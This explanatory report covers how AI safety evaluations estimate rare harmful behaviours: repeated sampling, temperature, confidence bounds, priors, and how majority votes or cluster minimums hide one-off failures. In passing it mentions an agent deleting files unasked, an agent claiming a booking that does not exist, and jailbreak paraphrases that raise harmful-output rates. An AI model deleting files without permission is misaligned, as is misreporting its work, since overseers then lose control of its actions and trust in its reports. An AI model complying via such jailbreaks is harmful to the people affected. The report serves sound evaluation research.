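# Rare and one-off harmful behaviours in AI safety evaluations: what they show and how their risk is estimated

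## What counts as a rare harmful behaviour, and why do small tests miss it?

A rare harmful behaviour is a harmful output or action that a language model produces in a very small share of its uses. The model might explain how to make a poison in reply to a question it almost always refuses, or delete a file without being asked while working as an agent on someone's computer. Developers and outside researchers look for such behaviour with safety evaluations, which consist of test prompts and a method for deciding whether each response is harmful. An evaluation usually has hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A behaviour that never appears in testing can therefore still occur daily in use.

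### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model takes in a prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response is complete. The same model can therefore give different responses to the same prompt. Suppose that for some dangerous request the model gives probability 0.9999 to the first word of a refusal and 0.0001 to the word "Sure". Nearly every response will be a refusal, but about one in 10,000 will begin with "Sure". Because each later token depends on the tokens before it, that response may well go on to comply.

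Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower settings shift probability towards the likeliest tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the single likeliest one, which is called greedy sampling. In principle, greedy sampling gives the same response every time, but in practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traced the variation to the server, which processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects rounding in the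 arithmetic, which can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. When he used routines that removed this dependence on batch size, all 1,000 responses matched.

Testing at temperature 0 shows only the model's most likely answer, and people whose product samples at a higher temperature will often get a different one. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee safety. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses at every temperature tested.

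### What evaluators count

This report counts harmful behaviours per run, meaning one sampled response or, for an agent that uses tools over many steps, one complete episode. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome, since a flight-booking agent can say it has made a booking that doesn't exist in the database. The choice of unit greatly changes the measured rate. An agent with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful action at each step has about a 1-in-500 chance of at least one over an episode of 200 steps.

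A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then labels each run harmful or not. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues used a classifier that scores each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, they would have counted at least as many of the same responses as harmful. The measured rate of harm therefore depends on the judge and its threshold as well as on the model.

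Two probabilities need separate names. The elicitation probability, a term from Jones and colleagues, belongs to one fixed prompt: it is the probability that a sampled output shows the harmful behaviour. The failure rate belongs to a whole distribution of prompts, and it is the average of their elicitation probabilities. Writing *p*(*x*) for the elicitation probability of prompt *x* and *D* for the distribution,

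$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,].$$

A failure rate means little without the distribution of inputs it was measured on. One failure in 1,000 requests for help with weapons is a very different finding from one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

### Unusual prompts and unlucky draws

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can come about in two ways. One prompt in every 1,000 may be odd, such as an elaborate role-play or a request in a little-used language, and make the model fail every time, while the others never do. Or every prompt may be ordinary, and the model fails once in every 1,000 runs of each. Angell and colleagues describe these as two axes of safety testing, the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. They argue that most existing work has explored the inputs, searching for bad prompts and drawing only one or a few responses to each.

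An evaluator who draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs each once cannot tell the two situations apart, because the number of failures follows the same binomial distribution in both, with an average of one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that after one run, the observed failure rate for any single prompt can only be 0 or 1. The results therefore don't show whether a failing prompt always fails or hardly ever does. The evaluator can find out by running the failing prompt again. In 20 more runs, a prompt that always fails will fail all 20 times, while an ordinary prompt has a 98% chance of not failing at all.

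Repetition also does different things to the precision of the estimate. If an evaluator draws *n* prompts and runs each *K* times, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(x)] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]}{K}\right).$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from the randomness of generation. Raising *K* shrinks only the second, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes about its own repeated tests. For example, a test might use 1,000 prompts when the true rate is 0.1%. If all the prompts are ordinary, running each one ten times instead of once cuts the standard error from 0.1 percentage points to about 0.03. If the failures all come from odd prompts, repeating the prompts leaves the standard error at 0.1 points, and only new prompts reduce it.

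With a fixed number of runs, testing more prompts is a better way to find at least one failure than repeating fewer prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is odd, running 100 prompts ten times each gives a 9.5% chance of including an odd one, against 63% for running 1,000 different prompts once. Failures on ordinary prompts turn up equally often under either plan. One run on each of many representative prompts, at the temperature that users get, gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, though it badly underestimates how many prompts can fail. This qualifies the claim in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* that testing with few samples per prompt systematically underestimates operational risk.

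Angell and colleagues measured that gap in five open models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording to get round that training, and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
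| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on greedy responses but end up ten points apart under repeated sampling. Part of the increase may come from temperature alone, because the comparison changes both the temperature and the number of samples. Judge errors also matter with this many samples. A judge that mislabelled one safe response in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of the requests. The judge flagged only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, which makes an error rate that high unlikely, at least on that model's responses, so most of the effect for the Llama models is probably real.

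A few repeated runs are unlikely to find a rare harmful behaviour. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three runs per prompt. That is sensible for learning how a model usually responds to a prompt, but if a prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, three runs will miss it 99.7% of the time. An attacker who keeps asking would get the harmful answer after 1,000 attempts on average.

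Real prompts range from ordinary to odd, and a small change in wording can move a request from one end of that range to the other. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safety training. For Phi-4, one question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated elicitation probability of about 1 in a million. For its worst paraphrase, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the probability was 19%. The lower figure is an indirect estimate, because 10,000 direct samples were too few to measure it, but the gap would still be very large if the estimate were off by a factor of 100. An evaluator who tested only the original question would have judged it safe.

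### The arithmetic of scale

If runs are independent and the failure rate is *r*, the probability of at least one failure in *n* runs is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n.$$

In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three trials in a row 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). By the same multiplication, if a model's failure rate is one in a million, 1,000 tests have a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, while a million uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

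Angell and colleagues, working through the same case in a footnote, approximate that second figure as *n* times *r*, which gives 1. But *nr* is the average number of failures, and it approximates the probability of at least one failure only when it is small. At this rate, a system used a million times a day would have no failures on 37% of days and several on others. Over a week, the probability of at least one failure is 99.9%.

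*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. The last column below multiplies that number by the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 tests | Chance of a failure in 1 million uses | Average failures a day at 2,627 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | 2.6 million |
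| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | over 99.99% | 26,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 2,600 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.6 |

So a behaviour that is rare per run can still happen many times a day. At a rate of one in a million messages, a user who sent 20 messages a day would wait about 137 years on average for a failure, while the company running the service would have one roughly every 33 seconds. Message volume has probably grown since July 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts the number of users well above the 700 million of that month, and OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started.

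The daily figures assume that the failure rate applies to all of that traffic. A rate measured on harmful requests applies only to those requests. If they make up one message in 1,000 and the model fails on one in a million of them, the average falls from 2,600 failures a day to 2.6.

When prompts differ in their elicitation probabilities, the probability of at least one failure is one minus the product of each prompt's probability of not causing a failure. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and in their experiments it could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability. Anthropic's summary of their work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, describes a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts but succeeds after a million attempts in real-world use.

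Bigger tests only partly solve this problem. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, an evaluator needs about three million runs, and the judge must assess each one. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the worst prompts from small samples. Users may also send kinds of prompts that the test set lacks, and more runs on the same set will not reveal the failures those prompts cause.

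### One harmful output in 1,000 conversations

A one-off failure is a harmful output or action that evaluators observe exactly once in an evaluation, such as a single harmful output in 1,000 test conversations, each from a different prompt.

An evaluator who finds one harmful response in 1,000 conversations might dismiss it as noise and report no failures. The judge could have made a mistake, 999 clean conversations look like a pass, and a second round of tests might well turn up nothing.

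She might instead treat it as a measurement. Her best single estimate of the failure rate would then be one in 1,000, though that estimate is unreliable because it rests on one event. If that rate held for traffic on the scale of ChatGPT's in 2025, there would be millions of harmful outputs a day.

Or she might read it as a sign of other failures that her test missed. Suppose the model has ten kinds of failure, each occurring in 1 in 10,000 conversations. Together they occur in 1 in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 conversations will on average turn up about one of the ten. Her estimate of the overall rate would be correct, but if she then fixed only the failure she saw, nine-tenths of the risk would remain.

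## What does one failure in a thousand tests say about the true rate?

One harmful output in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 1 in 39,500 or as high as 1 in 180. The evaluator calculates that range using only the number of conversations and the number of failures. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent draws from the distribution of prompts she wants to know about.

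### The likelihood of each count

Suppose each of *n* independent runs ends in failure with probability *r*. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly *k* failures:

$$P(k \mid r) = \binom{n}{k}\, r^k (1-r)^{n-k}.$$

For one failure this becomes *nr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Any of the *n* runs could be the one that fails, with probability *r*, and the other *n* − 1 must all pass. Once the evaluator has her result, she can hold *k* fixed and vary *r* to get a curve called the likelihood. With one failure it peaks at *r* = 1/*n*, so 1 in 1,000 is her best single estimate, but the peak is broad.

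| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 runs | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.04% |

A model that fails on average once in 10,000 runs would fail exactly once in 9% of 1,000-run tests. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs would do so about four times as often, so a single failure is only mild evidence for the higher rate.

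### Bounds for no failures and for one

The case of no failures is simpler. A clean result has probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks as *r* grows. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives the 95% upper bound:

$$r_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The "rule of three" uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed the rule in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For 1,000 runs with no failures, the bound is 0.3%. The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true rate is, bounds calculated this way will lie above it in at least 95% of tests.

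An example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand shows how little a small number of cases without a failure can prove. Radiologists knew that an old contrast agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then described 167 patients with no such reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

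With one failure, the upper bound is the rate at which a result of one failure or none would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^n + nr(1-r)^{n-1} = 0.05.$$

For large *n*, the upper bound is about 4.74/*n*. At *n* = 1,000 this is 0.47%, a little more than half again as high as it would be with no failures. In *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, Scholz (2007) derives such bounds exactly and shows how to calculate them with a spreadsheet's Beta distribution function.

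A two-sided interval also has a lower end, and it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The lower end is the rate at which the chance of at least one failure is 2.5%, which is 1 − 0.975<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 0.025/*n*. The upper end rises to about 5.57/*n*.

| Result | 95% bound or interval | At *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, one-sided | up to 3.00/*n* | up to 0.30% |
| No failures, two-sided | up to 3.69/*n* | up to 0.37% |
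| One failure, one-sided | up to 4.74/*n* | up to 0.47% |
| One failure, two-sided | 0.025/*n* to 5.57/*n* | 0.0025% to 0.56% |

Evaluators should say whether their upper limit comes from a one-sided or a two-sided confidence interval. For 1,000 cases with no failures, Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives an upper limit of 0.37% because it uses a two-sided interval, while the rule of three, which is one-sided, gives 0.30%.

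A one-off failure can matter even if the true rate is at the lower end of the range. If the failure was real and a rate of 0.0025% applied to all of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in June 2025, there would have been about 66,000 harmful outputs a day. Teams can use the upper end to plan how many tests to run. Scholz calculates that a team needs 3,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%. A team that sees one failure could continue to 4,744 runs, where a single failure gives the same bound. But this second chance to pass raises the probability that a model with a true rate of exactly 0.1% passes from 5% to about 7.6%, so the team needs to set the rule for extending the test before it starts.

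### Why plus-or-minus intervals fail

Many published error bars come from a shortcut. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, so evaluators report the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}}.$$

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows how this formula becomes unreliable near zero. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. With one failure in 1,000, the formula gives −0.10% to 0.30%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. The lower end falls below zero whenever the observed rate is above zero but less than 1/(1 + *n*/1.96²). At *n* = 1,000 that threshold is 0.38%, so this happens with one, two or three failures.

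The upper end is a worse problem, because 0.30% is only about half the exact figure of 0.56%. If the true rate is 0.1%, 37% of runs of a thousand tests will have no failures, and each of those runs will produce an interval containing only zero. Across all runs, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate just 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues warned against using intervals based on the bell curve for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, which drew true scores evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. For rare failures, 1,000 runs can still be too few, because the bell curve is a good approximation only when the test has produced a reasonable number of failures. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also performed poorly in the simulations.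 They can't help after a test with no failures, since every resample of 1,000 passes contains only passes.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that works better near zero. For one failure in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 0.018% to 0.56%. They consider the exact method in the table above too cautious, because its intervals contain the true rate more often than the stated 95%. Scholz prefers the exact method for rare accidents and defects for that reason. In this example, the choice hardly affects the upper end, which is usually what matters for safety.

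### How much the prior matters

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it with the result. The Beta distribution is a convenient choice because its two parameters work like counts. As Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* runs. After *k* failures in *n* new runs, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), with mean

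$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another common default and puts more weight near 0 and 100%. If an earlier version of the model failed about once in 10,000 runs and the evaluator expects the new one to be similar, she might instead use an informed prior such as Beta(1, 9999). The table shows what each prior implies for a test of 1,000 runs.

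| Prior | Mean after no failures | 95% upper bound after no failures | Mean after one failure | 95% upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.47% |
| Jeffreys | 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 0.39% |
| Informed | 0.009% | 0.027% | 0.018% | 0.043% |

Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the rate lies below each of these bounds, which is how people often misread confidence bounds. The posterior means under the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by a factor of two after a clean test but only by a third after one failure. *First time seeing a rare event* (2023) uses the Jeffreys prior for the one-failure case and gives a two-sided interval of 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n*. The upper end is close to the exact one-sided bound of 4.74/*n* only by coincidence.

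The informed prior lowers every figure by a factor of about five to eleven, because the earlier 10,000 runs count for ten times as much as the new 1,000. How much weight the earlier runs should get is a matter of judgement. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the error bars depend only on the test results. Winkler and colleagues object that default priors are unrealistic for rare events, since they assign a 50% chance that the rate is above one half. Nobody believes that about a model trained to refuse harmful requests. But a new training run can introduce failures that the old model never had, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to choose a low prior. An evaluator who uses an informed prior should publish it alongside the exact interval, so that readers can substitute a prior of their own.

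Two priors with the same mean can also give very different estimates after a first failure. One failure multiplies the estimated mean by (*a* + 1)/*a* compared with a clean test of the same length, so with *a* = 1 the mean doubles. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with *a* = 0.042, and after 167 patients without a reaction the mean was 0.022%. One reaction among those patients would have made it 0.53%, about 25 times as high, because a prior with such a small *a* puts most of its weight on rates extremely close to zero, and one event rules out most of those rates.

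A cautious bound can also mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%, while using the mean from an informed prior put it at about 5%. The bound made the disorder look less likely because it assumed a higher false-positive rate. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes the highest plausible error rate for her judge will be too quick to dismiss a harmful output as the judge's mistake.

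### Repeated runs of the same prompt

All these bounds assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the evaluator had tested 100 prompts ten times each, and the model either always fails or never fails on a given prompt. She then has only 100 independent observations of how often prompts cause failures. If all 1,000 runs are clean, her upper bound is 3%, ten times what the rule of three gives for 1,000 independent runs.

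If one of the 100 prompts fails all ten times, counting runs and counting prompts both give an estimate of 1%. Ten failures in 1,000 runs give an exact interval of 0.48% to 1.8%, while one failing prompt in 100 gives 0.025% to 5.4%. Only the wider interval is justified, because the ten failures all come from the same prompt and show nothing about how many other prompts would fail.

Real test sets are rarely this extreme. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) estimated the success probability for each of 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution across prompts changed a lot. Two tests with the same average rate can therefore need very different allowances for repetition.

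Survey statisticians use the design effect to make that allowance. If runs come in groups of *m* and the correlation between results in the same group is *ρ*, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 526 independent runs. The formula approximates the variance, so the effective sample size shouldn't simply replace *n* in the exact interval. It also requires a value for *ρ*, which can't be estimated from a test with no failures and can barely be estimated from a test with one. The usual correction to the standard error for grouped data changes almost nothing when there is only one failure, however strong the true correlation is. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction failed in small simulated tests and that only a Bayesian model of the groups produced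 accurate intervals. Even that model depends heavily on its prior when there are so few failures.

A failure rate can be measured per prompt or per response, and the two can differ. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.1% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. The number could be from 4 to 20, so the rate per response, which is what a user experiences, could be from 0.24% to 1.2% in that sample.

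### How strongly a result favours one rate over another

Kaur mainly examines how much a test result should sway someone choosing between two particular failure rates. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and readers can check it themselves. Kaur assumes the failure rates and does not measure them in any model.

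The method compares a higher rate *r*<sub>1</sub>, which would be unacceptable, with a lower rate *r*<sub>0</sub>, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under *r*<sub>1</sub> divided by its probability under *r*<sub>0</sub>. Multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. For a clean sheet, meaning no failures in *n* runs, and for exactly one failure, the ratios are

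$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}\right)^{n}, \qquad \Lambda_1 = \frac{r_1}{r_0}\left(\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The clean-sheet ratio is always below 1, so it favours the lower rate. The ratio for one failure has two opposing parts, because the failure is more likely under the higher rate but getting that many passes is more likely under the lower one.

If the true failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.61 after 1,000 runs with no failures and 1.21 after 1,000 runs with one. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability of the higher rate at 38% after no failures and 55% after one, so neither result is strong evidence for one rate over the other.

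Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The table gives Kaur's results for 520 runs, the number of harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set. The lower rate is always half the higher one. The last column adds whether one failure favours the higher or lower rate, which follows from the formula.

| Higher rate | Clean sheet | One failure | One failure favours |
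|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits | 2.8 bits | the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits | 0.9 bits | the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits | 0.63 bits | the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits | 0.96 bits | the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits | 0.996 bits | the higher rate |

A single failure can be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates when the higher rate would produce several failures. In 520 runs, a rate of 1% would produce 5.2 failures on average, and a rate of 0.5% would produce 2.6. One failure is fewer than expected at either rate, but it is nearly seven times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

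Suppose we are comparing two possible failure rates, and the lower is half the higher. If the higher rate is about 0.69/*n*, no failures in *n* runs supports the lower rate as strongly as one failure supports the higher. Kaur calls this the crossing rate, and it is 0.13% for 520 runs and 0.07% for 1,000. One failure is stronger evidence than none if the higher rate is below the crossing rate, and weaker if it is above. At twice the crossing rate, one failure favours neither rate, and above that it favours the lower one.

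Kaur's abstract describes zero failures above the crossing rate as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". This is misleading for most of that range. At 1% and 0.5%, both results favour the lower rate, so they don't conflict. With 520 runs, zero failures outweighs opposing evidence from a single failure only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

The strength of the evidence from one failure also depends on which rates are compared. Kaur compares each rate with half of it, so a single failure can never provide more than one bit of evidence for the higher rate. Suppose instead that a developer had claimed a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the evaluator suspected 1 in 1,000. One failure in 1,000 runs would shift the odds towards the evaluator's suspicion by a factor of 37, or 5.2 bits, while no failures would shift them towards the developer's claim by a factor of only 2.7. One failure is therefore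 weak evidence about whether a rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, but it can be strong evidence against a claim that the rate is extremely low.

Kaur uses the term evidential ceiling for the most that any single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. The strongest possible evidence of safety is a set of runs with no failures, so the ceiling for such evidence depends on how many runs the budget allows. Suppose an evaluator is comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. To favour the lower rate by a factor of ten, she needs 458 runs without a failure when the higher rate is 1%, but 46,049 when it is 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 runs, she cannot reach even a factor of two once the higher rate falls below about 0.0014%.

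These numbers all depend on the trials being independent, but benchmark prompts often share templates or paraphrase one another. In Kaur's measurements of shared wording, benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to real user queries. This suggests that the trials may not be independent, although similar wording doesn't prove that prompts fail together.

In an extreme case, the 520 prompts would be 52 families of ten, and each family would pass or fail as a block. Zero failures would then provide 0.38 bits of evidence for a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, instead of 3.8 bits. One failing family would favour the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, whereas one failure among 520 independent prompts favours the lower rate. Real families are probably less uniform, because Angell and colleagues found very large differences between paraphrases of the same request. If the correlation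 within each family were 0.1, zero failures would provide roughly 2 bits after adjusting for the design effect.

The same problem arises when a person attacks a model by adapting each message to the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, but one campaign can still be very informative. If an expert would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign gives 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe. That is as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would give if unsafe models misbehaved on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. The expert's success rates are illustrative, and measuring the 90% would require trying the same attack on models already known to be unsafe.

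## Does discarding one-off failures as noise bias the estimate?

Leaving one-off failures out of the count makes the estimated failure rate too low, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a factor of ten or more. If the evaluator with one harmful output in 1,000 conversations treats it as noise, she will report a rate of 0% with an upper bound of 0.30%, as if the test had found no failures. She would then report the same bound whether she saw no failures or one. A model with a true rate just above 0.30% gives one of those two results 20% of the time, so her "95%" bound has only 80% confidence.

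### How one-off failures disappear

Some evaluators remove rare failures on purpose. More often they lose them through a choice they made for some other reason.

Evaluators commonly discard rare failures as a side effect of testing each prompt once at temperature 0, a setting they choose to make results repeatable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of its examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with probabilities of being right spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, because greedy sampling rounds every probability to 0 or 1. This rounding always removes rare failures, though it can also exaggerate common ones, since a prompt that fails 60% of the time at temperature 1 will always fail at temperature 0. Miller recommends sampling several answers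 to each question and averaging their scores.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses a single jailbreak prompt to illustrate the problem. The greedy response passed automatic filters and human inspection, but several sampled responses were harmful. The researchers picked this prompt because its greedy response was safe, so the example can't show how common such prompts are.

Evaluators who run each prompt several times have to combine the results. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, lists several ways to do this. The default is the average, which preserves the failure rate. Other options include a majority vote and a rule that counts a result only if it occurs at least a chosen number of times. The table shows the average score each method would give for five runs per prompt, if every prompt had the same elicitation probability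 and each harmful response scored 1.

| Elicitation probability | Average | Majority of five | At least two of five | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.10% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.12% | 2.3% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote nearly removes rare failures from the results and makes common ones look more common. Inspect can also take the maximum score for each prompt. If harmful responses score 1, this counts a prompt as a failure when any of its five responses is harmful, but if safe responses score 1, it does so only when all five are harmful.

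People usually take a majority vote to get a stable label for each prompt, and losing rare failures is a side effect. *The Instability of Safety* treats the majority label from 20 responses as the ground truth. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 20 runs, the correct label is therefore a refusal, and a single test that catches the compliance counts as a mistake. For Llama-3.1-8B, the study finds that a single greedy run agrees with the majority of five greedy runs 98.7% of the time. This shows that greedy results are fairly repeatable, but not how the model behaves at higher temperatures. The study preserves rare failures in another measure, the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in 20 runs, which was 18% to 28% depending on the model. Voting would give an accurate failure rate if the product itself generated several responses and returned one from the majority.

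A rule that a failure must recur is usually deliberate. OpenAI (2026) set one for its Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders who report safety problems. To qualify, reports about text that an attacker plants to take control of someone else's AI agent must describe an attack that works at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 10% of the time falls short, although someone who tried it on 1,000 agents would take over about 100. OpenAI uses the rule to decide which reports to accept, so it would bias an estimate only if someone used the accepted reports to work out how often such attacks succeed.

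Minimum cluster sizes are also deliberate, but they exist to protect privacy. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study real conversations without staff reading them. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar ones into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio then discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a small cluster might identify a person or a small business. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can leak from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that minimum would hide any behaviour rarer than 1 in 2,000, even if all the examples landed in one cluster.

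Anthropic switches these minimums off for safety investigations and lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results. But Clio still looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". It may put one extreme conversation in a large cluster of milder ones, whose description is unlikely to mention it. Clio is better at finding misuse spread across many conversations. For example, it uncovered a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules individually.

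Rounding is the simplest way to drop a failure from the reported results. A table in whole percentages shows any rate below 0.5% as 0%, such as four failures in 1,000 runs or 49 in 10,000. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the number of failures and the number of runs.

### What happens when singletons are dropped

The damage from a recurrence rule depends on how the failures divide into types. Suppose a model has 1,000 failure types, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run, so that its total failure rate is 1%. In 10,000 runs, an evaluator can expect about 100 failures. The probability of seeing a given type exactly once is

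$$np(1-p)^{n-1} \approx 0.1 \times e^{-0.1} \approx 0.09,$$

where *n* is the number of runs and *p* is the probability of that type. About 90 of the 100 failures will therefore be singletons. The other nine or ten will come from about five types, most of which appear twice. If the evaluator drops the singletons, her estimate falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

More generally, a failure survives the rule only if at least one of the other *n* − 1 runs shows the same type. The average estimate after dropping singletons is therefore

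$$\sum_i p_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^{n-1}\right].$$

The next table applies this formula to five models that all have a true failure rate of 1%, again with 10,000 runs each.

| Number of failure types | Probability of each | Expected singletons | Average estimate without singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost none | 1.00% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 1.00% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 37 | 0.63% |
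| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 0.095% |
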